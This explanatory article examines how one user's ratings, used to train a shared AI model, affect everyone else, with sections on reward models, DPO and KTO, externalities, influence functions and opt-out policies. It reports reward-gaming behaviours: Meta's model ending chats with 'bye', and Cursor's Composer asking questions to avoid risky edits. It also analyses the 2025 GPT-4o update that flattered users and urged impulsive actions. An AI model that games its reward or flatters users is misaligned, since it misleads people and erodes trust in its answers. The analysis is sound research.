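# How One User's Feedback Affects Everyone Else When a Shared AI Model Is Updated

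## How does one person's rating change a model that everyone uses?

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that take a prompt and produce a reply piece by piece, using a very large set of numbers called parameters. Companies set these numbers by training the model, first to predict text, most of it from the web, and then to give the kind of replies people want. Feedback from people guides much of this second stage, called post-training.

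A rating is any feedback a person gives on a model's output, such as a thumbs up, a choice between two answers, or a written correction. The person who gives it is a rater, whether an ordinary user or someone the company pays. A product's users normally all use a shared model, with one set of parameters, so an update trained on some people's ratings affects everyone. A user who presses thumbs up on a cheerful reply helps, very slightly, to make replies more cheerful for strangers, some of whom would have preferred drier ones. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, a gain or loss that one person's action causes to others and that the person does not bear. Voting theory is also relevant, because training has to turn many conflicting ratings into a single way of behaving.

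### From the button to the release

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process, from a user's rating to an updated model, for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they did so for about 0.1% of replies. Each logged example contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it did not. A reply that the user disliked and one that the user simply didn't rate would therefore both be labelled 0.

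The team pooled a million such examples and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the rare positive cases would have some influence. At the natural rate, it would take roughly 100 million replies to collect the 100,000 hearts in that pool. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the hearts worked against safe behaviour. The researchers tried removing the offending examples with an automatic safety classifier, but this brought only marginal improvement, so they did no major filtering. They left even adversarial votes in the data and relied on a separate safety signal to offset them.

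They used this pool to train a reward model, which scores how good an output is, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. Then they trained the chat model. It wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update moved the chat model towards the highest-scoring one. The scoring also included helpfulness and safety, both learned from paid annotators, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chat model and 0.3 in another. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher. A single heart is one example in a million, and only the pool as a whole changes the model visibly.

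Ratings can also affect which model people get without being used in training. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live heart rate, and Han and colleagues recommend using the score, together with other checks, to decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI uses ratings both in training and in release decisions. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each major ChatGPT update combines many small changes to post-training. The candidate model then goes through automatic evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and safety checks. Next, a small share of users tries it, and the company compares their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. OpenAI wrote this account after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT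 flatter its users.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on what users do with its output and can release a new version about every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In that time, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live sessions, converts them into reward, updates the model's parameters and tests for regressions. It works quickly partly because feedback is most useful for the version of the model that produced the rated output, and becomes less useful as the model changes.

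### Training through a reward model

Meta's hearts were single votes. The more usual raw material is the comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

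Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores, or rewards. P(A beats B) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A, and exp is the exponential function. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 88% when A is two points ahead.

The reward model is a neural network that computes r. Developers fit it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger the more the current scores favoured the rejected answer. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A and nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit puts A about 0.85 points ahead. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters had the same taste and each chose A with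 a probability of 70%. The formula has no variable for the rater, so lasting disagreement between people is treated the same way as random variation in one person's judgement. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method in general treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a single truth.

In the second half of this route the developer trains the shared model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

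average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's. The number β sets how strongly the reward can change those probabilities. Without the penalty, training would favor whatever text scored highest, including odd text unlike anything the raters saw. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward).

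That multiplication can turn a slight preference among raters into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that about 55% of raters prefer that answer. With β at 1, the new model gives it 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 10, the new model gives it 88% of the time, so the 45% of raters who still prefer the other answer now rarely see it.

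### Training on the ratings directly

A second family of methods does without the separate reward model. In the words of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these methods take "gradient steps directly on preference data". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, and it follows from the optimum just described. If the new probability equals the old one multiplied by exp(β × reward), up to a constant for each prompt, then one can run the equation backwards and read a reward off the model's own probabilities:

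r(x, A) = (1/β) × log(new probability of A / old probability of A) + a constant for the prompt

Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, because both answers belong to the same prompt. The resulting loss contains only the shared model, a frozen copy of its starting point, and the raters' choices. Training on a pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy, so the loss already includes the restraint on drifting from that copy.

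DPO needs pairs of answers, but a thumbs up or thumbs down rates only one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) works with these single votes. Like DPO, it computes the ratio of the rated answer's new probability to its old one. It then compares that ratio with a reference point, which is roughly how far the model has drifted on average from its starting version. A thumbs up pushes the ratio above the reference point, and a thumbs down pushes it below. The push fades once the ratio is well past that point in the intended direction. Developers can weight the two kinds of vote differently when one is much more common.

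Both routes remain in use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on post-training, describes reward modelling and DPO as parts of the standard recipe. With reward modelling, a rating changes the reward model, whose scores for new answers to new prompts are then used to train the shared model. With DPO, the rating is used to train the shared model directly. Either way, the rating affects the parameters that produce everyone's replies, so the choice of method matters less to other users than one might expect.

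### Why a rating reaches people and prompts it was never about

Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that makes a rewarded reply more likely. In an ordinary shared model, no parameter is reserved for one user or prompt, so the same step also changes the probabilities of replies to other prompts. To a first approximation, the shift for another reply depends on how similar the parameter changes that would favour it are to those that favoured the rated reply. (The shift is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients.) A thumbs up on a chatty answer about cooking would probably have little effect on a proof in algebra and rather more on an answer about gardening.

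Companies want ratings to affect more than the rated conversations, because raters see only a tiny sample of possible conversations. Halpern and colleagues note that what the system learns has to carry over from rated answers to unseen ones, from the chosen prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to the wider population. The usual data contains nothing that stops a rating from affecting the answers other people get. Meta's examples consisted of a conversation, a reply and a label, so a model trained on them can tailor its behaviour to people like the rater only as far as the conversation reveals who is asking.

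Meta's users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and a reply containing the word "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. Han and colleagues found that after training with the higher weight on hearts, the model said goodbye in conversations that other people had not finished. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model ended its replies with a follow-up question about half as often. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and said it again on the next turn.

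A saved instruction, by contrast, doesn't change the model's parameters. If a user tells an assistant to keep its answers short, the product stores that text and supplies it to the model with that user's later prompts, so nobody else's answers get shorter. Memory features, which store facts and preferences from earlier chats, also affect only that user. OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that memory and model training have separate settings, and that the one for training is called "Improve the model for everyone".

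### Kinds of feedback, and who gives it

Thumbs, hearts and side-by-side choices are explicit feedback because the person means to judge the output. A company infers implicit signals from behaviour, such as whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. Cursor checks whether code written by its Composer model stays in the user's project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. These signals are plentiful, but they don't cover everything the model does. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues had to change the reward to stop the rate of edits from collapsing.

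In written feedback, users explain what was wrong with a reply, often in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that in the later turns more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request, a correction or a demand for more detail. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on such follow-up messages without ratings, and the models' scores on instruction-following tests rose slightly.

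Positive feedback was less trustworthy than negative feedback in the same study by Liu and colleagues. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A company that reinforced whatever users praised would teach the shared model to comply with such requests from everyone.

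Paid annotators follow written guidelines, often on prompts that the company has selected, whereas users judge a reply by whether it served their purpose at the time. Google combines the two sources. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of users' chats, assess whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. As Meta gave more weight to users' hearts, the helpfulness score, which came from annotators, fell by 4% in the milder version and by 16% in the stronger one. A company therefore changes the model for everyone when it changes the balance between the two groups, though the lower scores don't prove that users were wrong about what they liked.

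### What companies may train on, and how to opt out

The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in late 2026 are broadly alike for personal accounts. OpenAI trains on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT by default. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls in Settings. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, whatever the setting. By default, it also does not train on conversations in business, education and healthcare workspaces or on data that developers send through its API. Codex, its coding product, has a separate setting for material from the user's coding environment, and OpenAI may still use sessions in a special-access programme called Daybreak when the main setting is off.

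Google's equivalent is the "Keep activity" setting, which users manage in Gemini Apps activity. While it is on, Google may use chats to train its AI models, but it excludes audio recordings and live video unless the user opts in. When it is off, Google does not train on future chats, and it never trains on temporary chats.

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans could let it train on their chats, which it said would lead to "better models for all users". Existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. Anthropic presents this as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. The setting is called "Help Improve our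 AI models" and is under Settings, then Privacy. Turning it off keeps both new and previously stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in runs that have already started and in models that already exist, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

All three companies make an exception for ratings when a user has opted out of training. After a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects the feedback together with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, and may keep what its reviewers have read for up to three years. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity, and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. The stored conversation includes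 any custom style or stated preferences, so an instruction that a user saved for private use can end up in the training data. A rating can also make conversations from Anthropic's commercial accounts available for training.

These settings control only what a person contributes. Someone who turns off training and never rates anything still gets a model shaped by other people's ratings.

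## In what sense is a rating an externality, and how can it be measured?

One person's rating affects another only if the second person's model would have been different without it. A simple game makes this comparison precise. Each user i chooses a rating, or chooses to give none. Training is a function that turns the full list of ratings into one model, and each user j has a utility u_j, a number for how well a given model serves j. The externality of i on j is then

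E(i → j) = u_j(model trained on all ratings) − u_j(model trained on all ratings except i's)

The externality of user i's rating on user j is positive if j is better off because i rated, and negative if j is worse off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and compares the externality to a quantity that economists use to set payments in auctions.

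The definition holds everyone else's ratings fixed, so the size of an externality depends on the other ratings in the pool. A complaint about long answers changes a model trained on ten ratings more than one trained on a million. User j can be affected without rating anything. The definition also leaves out what user i gains, which matters when a company decides whether i's feedback should influence the model.

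### Three users and one answer length

Suppose three users want answers of different lengths, on a scale from 0 (terse) to 1 (expansive). The first wants 0, the second 0.4 and the third 0.5. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the length they want and the length they get. Training sets the length to the mean of the three, 0.3, so the losses are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, or 0.14 in total.

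Without the first user, the model would settle on 0.45 and the other two would each lose only 0.0025. With the first user they lose 0.05 between them, so the first user's rating costs them 0.045. The same calculation for each user gives:

| User | Length wanted | Model without this user | Cost to the other two | User's own gain from rating | Total loss without this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
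| First | 0 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.1125 | 0.2075 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.1475 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0500 | 0.1700 |

The first user, who prefers terse answers, does the most harm to the others. Yet excluding that user's feedback would raise the total loss from 0.14 to 0.2075, because that user would then get answers that are far too long. A negative externality therefore isn't enough to justify excluding someone. In this example, every rater gains 2.5 times what the others lose in total. When losses are squared and the model is set to the mean of the raters' preferences, this ratio stays above 2 for any number of raters.

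A total can also hide opposing effects. The second user's rating harms the first user by 0.0275 and benefits the third by 0.0225, but the table shows only the difference of 0.005.

Whether the first user should be included depends on who else uses the model. Suppose ten more people use it who never rate and who want a length of 0.5. The first user's rating moves the model from 0.45 to 0.3, which leaves each of them worse off by 0.0375. Their total loss is 0.375, far more than the three raters' net gain of 0.0675 from including the first user. If the ten people wanted 0.1 instead, the same rating would benefit each of them by 0.0825. We can't tell which case holds from ratings alone, because these ten people give none.

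### Corrections that help everyone and tastes that do not

The three users disagree about taste, so each one's rating harms the other two taken together. But if a user reports a factual error, such as a wrong date, and training fixes it, everyone who later asks the question benefits.

Feedback that should apply to everyone and feedback that should not are both common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and used a language model to classify whether each should apply to all future users who ask the same question. The model classified 47.9% of them as applying to all such users. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. In one case classified as not applying to everyone, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be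 vegan. Training on that remark could lead a model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

The researchers then had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. In answers they had deliberately corrupted, a small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without, while a larger model fixed 96% and 86%. The gains were similar on real conversations, though there the automatic check agreed only weakly with human judgement. These results show that corrections carry information the model lacks, which is a precondition for helping other users, but they do not yet show that a model retrained on those corrections helps them.

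Companies may also undervalue such corrections. In real cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, a strong model used as a judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A developer who used this judge to choose which feedback to train on would discard many useful corrections.

Economists expect people to supply too little of anything that mostly benefits others. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) applies this idea to a group that trains a common model. Each participant pays a fixed cost per data point, and everyone receives a model whose accuracy depends on the total amount of data. Participants add data only while the accuracy they gain from one more point is worth more to them than its cost. The participant with the lowest cost stops last, and by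 then nobody else has a reason to add anything. As a result, almost nobody contributes, which the paper calls catastrophic free-riding.

Participants can contribute far less data than would be best for the group. In one example, accuracy equals a ceiling minus 2√(k/m), where m is the number of data points and k is the difficulty of the task. With 1,000 identical participants, the best pool for the group is 100 times the size of the one they would actually produce. Private costs make the shortfall worse. *Paid with Models* (2024) proves that, if participants also have nothing to gain outside the scheme, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. Withdrawing data can also be a form of free-riding. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) treats leaving one's data in a model as a voluntary contribution, and the people with the most reason to remove theirs are those who care least about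 accuracy. The same reasoning would apply to users who switch off training on their chats but keep using the product.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to give each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much they contributed. A company that serves everyone the same model can't do this. Their theory also fits ratings imperfectly because it treats contributing as purely a burden, whereas a thumbs down takes a second and may relieve some annoyance. Meta's low rate of hearts is consistent with free-riding, but many users may not have known they could give one.

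With matters of taste, users can have too much incentive to rate rather than too little. In the table above, the first user gains the most from rating and also harms the others the most. If people rate when they stand to gain, a company will receive too few corrections and a disproportionate number of ratings from people with unusual tastes.

### Harm between people who want the same thing

One group's data can hurt another even when their tastes don't conflict. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) studied algorithms that serve a stream of users and learn from each result. They measured a minority's regret, meaning how much worse its members do than they would with the best available choices. The group externality is the minority's regret when the algorithm serves everyone minus its regret when the same algorithm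 serves only the minority.

In one example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Within the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. The service follows a standard rule that favours options it has little data on, to learn about them. Because the majority supplies plenty of data on the top bridge, the service sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If the top bridge is faster, those drivers lose time because of the majority's data. If the service had served only the minority, it would have had more data on the bottom bridge than on the top one, and would have sent those drivers over the top.

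If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's data helps the same drivers. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, where T is the number of users. The minority's regret then stays below a fixed bound in the favourable case and grows in proportion to √T in the unfavourable one. They proved that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results, because T observations are too few to tell the cases apart reliably.

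The harm in this example is small at any realistic scale. With a million users, the bridges differ by 0.001 units of reward and about 2,500 people have a choice, so together they can lose at most about 2.5 units. The theorem matters more for showing that extra data from other people can make a learner serve someone worse, even when one policy would be best for everyone.

It also depends on the learner experimenting on its users, so it is more relevant to side-by-side answers and trial releases than to training on a fixed set of old ratings. Raghavan and colleagues found that the negative externality almost disappears if users' circumstances vary enough and the algorithm always picks the option that currently looks best.

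### Estimating the effect without retraining

Measuring an externality exactly means training the model twice, with and without user i. Nobody can afford to do that for each of a million raters. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model:

E(i → j) ≈ −(1/N) × ∇u_j · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Here N is the number of ratings and ℓ_i is the training loss on i's rating. The gradient ∇ℓ_i points in the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, so training on the rating pushes the model the opposite way. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the model. i's rating helps j if the resulting shift points the same way as ∇u_j, the direction in which j's utility rises fastest.

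In the three-user example, the formula predicts that removing the first user would move the model from 0.3 to 0.4, but it would actually move to 0.45. The formula also estimates that including the first user raises the other two users' total loss by 0.06, when the true increase is 0.045. As more raters are added, the estimated effect on a typical individual becomes more accurate, but the estimated increase in everyone else's total loss approaches twice the true figure. This error arises because the estimate follows a straight line, while the others' total loss is curved. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second-order term for this curvature, which lowers the estimate in the example to 0.04.

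In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to human ratings. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then estimated how much each label worsened the model's predictions on a separate set of comparisons in which the better answer was short, using this set in place of one user's utility. A flipped label scored as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. When they applied the method to the original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels ranked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

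If the separate set held one user's choices, the same calculation would estimate every rating's externality on that user, or at least its effect on the reward model's fit to those choices. Min and colleagues detected the flipped labels with as few as 50 comparisons. But their success rate fell from 80% to 62% when the separate set came from a different dataset, so the user's choices would have to resemble the training data.

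### Where influence estimates go wrong

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption because their losses have flat and downward-curving regions and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. For such networks, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains, the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the finished model would change if a developer adjusted it to give one example less weight while keeping its parameters and predictions close to what they were. A company that updates an existing model may care more about this change than about the effect of retraining from scratch.

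Training starts from random parameters and takes examples in random order, so two runs on identical ratings produce different models, which makes the externality harder to measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the change it causes in the distribution of models that training might produce. The externality on j could then be the difference the rating makes to j's average utility across runs. This average can miss changes in how much the results vary. In one small experiment in the paper, removing one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. For a single rating among a million, the variation between runs would probably be much larger than any effect on the average.

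Adding up estimates for single ratings can also misstate their combined effect, which matters because one user may give hundreds of similar ratings. In the three-user example, removing only the second user would save the first user 0.0275, and removing only the third would save 0.05. Removing both would save 0.09, more than the sum of 0.0775, because when only one leaves, the other still pulls the model towards longer answers. Heo and colleagues' second-order term also covers pairs of examples within a group. Across six combinations of dataset and small model, it matched the results of retraining substantially better than adding up individual influences did.

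The formula leaves out a loop in reinforcement learning, in which each piece of data changes the model and the changed model generates the data for the next round. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that ignoring this loop can produce errors that compound exponentially over the rounds, so it measures influence only within a single round. Cursor's frequently retrained coding model has the same kind of loop, since one user's reaction affects which suggestions other users later see and react to.

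An estimate that seems to identify an influential rater may have found only someone whose ratings produce large updates. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then tested whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did more than four times better than chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method that did look for the behaviour.

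Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar check on ordinary language-model training. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, so they knew where each model had learned it. Examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. Influence scores are thus a reasonable way to choose ratings for a person to review, but weak evidence for blaming or rewarding one rater.

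### The impact vector

The general definition requires calculating utility separately for every affected person. Wojtowicz and colleagues simplify this by summarising everything about a model that matters for welfare in one list of numbers, the impact vector.

They describe each answer by a set of features, such as its length and warmth. In a choice between two answers, the vector α is the difference between their features. Each person j has a preference vector θ_j, which gives the value that j places on each feature, so j's utility gain from getting the first answer instead of the second is α · θ_j. The model has a vector θ of the same kind, and gives the first answer with probability σ(α · θ), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The impact vector is

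ψ(θ) = average over all choices of α × (σ(α · θ) − ½)

The average covers the choices that the model faces in use, and the ½ compares the model with a coin flip. On any one choice, j's welfare is α · θ_j multiplied by the amount by which the model's probability exceeds ½. Since θ_j is the same in every choice, it can come outside the average:

welfare of j = θ_j · ψ(θ)

Each person's welfare is therefore linear in the impact vector, even though it is not linear in the model's parameters. The externality becomes

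E(i → j) = θ_j · (ψ with i's ratings − ψ without them)

A single shift in ψ determines the effect on every user. Suppose that half of a model's choices are between a longer and a shorter answer, and the other half are between a warmer and a cooler one, with a difference of one unit each time. If the model picks the longer answer 80% of the time and the warmer one 60% of the time, its impact vector ψ is (0.15, 0.05). If it would pick the longer answer only 70% of the time without user i, its impact vector would be (0.10, 0.05). User i's ratings therefore shift the impact by (0.05, 0). Someone who values length at −2 and warmth at 1 loses 0.10, and someone who values both at 1 gains 0.05.

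The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat faces, symmetric about the origin. The shape is the sum of one line segment per choice, each running from always giving one answer to always giving the other. In this example it is a square with corners at (±0.25, ±0.25). A model at the centre picks between answers with equal probability, while a model at a corner makes each choice the same way every time. Each point inside the shape corresponds to exactly one set of parameters, ignoring parameter changes that affect no choice. The corners are limits that a model approaches as its parameters grow.

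Because welfare is linear, some corner is always best for any one person and for any weighted sum of people's welfare. The person who dislikes length does best with short, warm answers, at (−0.25, 0.25), and the other person does best with long, warm ones, at (0.25, 0.25). The first person feels more strongly about length, so total welfare is highest at that person's corner, where the second person does no better than with a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this geometry to build strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

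The framework also gives an exact formula for how total welfare changes when a rating gets slightly more weight. The change is the product of two numbers. The first is the gap between the rater's probability of choosing an answer and the model's, so a rating that only confirms what the model already does has no effect. The second is how much total welfare depends on the direction in which the rating moves the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary training on pooled ratings makes these effects average to zero across the training data. The best possible weighting would make every effect zero. Ordinary training can therefore give some ratings too much weight and others too little.

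All this assumes that each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. This can still describe nonlinear preferences. The three users above each have an ideal length, which no linear function of length can represent, but adding squared length as a second feature makes it possible. The assumption fails if the features omit something people care about, or if training changes the features themselves. It also rules out a taste for variety, because welfare is an average over separate choices.

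Stakes are also hard to compare between people because each person's preference vector is inferred from their choices, and under the Bradley–Terry model someone who chooses more consistently gets larger values. A decisive person therefore counts as having more at stake than a hesitant person with the same tastes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding squared features to their models of human choices. This clearly improved predictions in only one of four datasets, on kidney allocation, where the externalities calculated with and without the squared terms had a correlation of 0.97. The dataset closest to chatbot training contains 2,387 people's choices between language-model answers, with about 57 comparisons per person. Its externality estimates were much noisier. Estimates from two random halves of each person's comparisons had a correlation of only 0.39. A company with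 that much data per person could not reliably estimate how much one user's ratings help or harm another, although averages over large groups should be steadier.

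## What has happened when feedback from some users changed the model for all?

Companies can notice that an update has gone wrong without person-by-person estimates. In the best-documented cases, a company saw its model's overall behaviour change, looked for the cause and published part of what it found.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it gave users the answers they seemed to want. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also described more serious effects, saying that the model had validated users'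 doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April version added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

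A new signal can make training favour flattery even at a modest weight. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer four points higher. Training will favour the flattering answer once the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the main signal's weight.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked fine, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users who tried the version in a live test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from four employees that this candidate, known internally as HH, beat the others because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off and was too eager to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called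 this the wrong decision.

The live test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same signals as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. The test also reported totals, so a version that slightly pleased most people but served a few badly could still win. It was also short, and a compliment that is pleasant once may be tiresome or harmful after a month. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

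Complaints began at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but it had gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose. Because one set of parameters held both the tone and the coding skill, users who disliked the flattery still got some of it.

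OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with personality or reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and would give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, noting that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

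Only part of the harm was an externality: the harm to people who wanted or needed candour and got flattery because others had rewarded it. Someone who rewards flattery and then makes a bad decision because of it has misjudged their own interests. OpenAI's accounts do not separate these two kinds of harm. The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases can't be used to measure the effect of the thumbs signal, because HH was in use for less than a week and other sycophantic versions came before and after it.

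### How much did the ratings contribute?

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's firmer account, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account compares HH with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so neither can be used to calculate the externality.

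Later research suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than this episode implies, and that the preference depends on who is asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. An automatic grader scored how much each answer validated the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer.

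| Source of the choices | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers choosing the more helpful answer (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Visitors voting on a public website (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. The groups differed most when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. Of the three groups, the Arena voters probably resemble ChatGPT's users most, since they judge answers to their own prompts. A company could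 make its model more or less flattering for everyone by changing which people rate its answers.

Models can also be sycophantic before they are trained on any ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of their training, using three benchmarks. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. After it, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence against blaming ratings for sycophancy in general. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, where flattery increased from one update to the next and the company had just added a reward for pleasing users.

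*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. It proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Training can therefore increase sycophancy even when the average preference for agreement is weak, if that preference is strong among the highest-scoring answers. The model learns to give flattering answers in earlier stages of training, and the ratings then affect how often it gives them.

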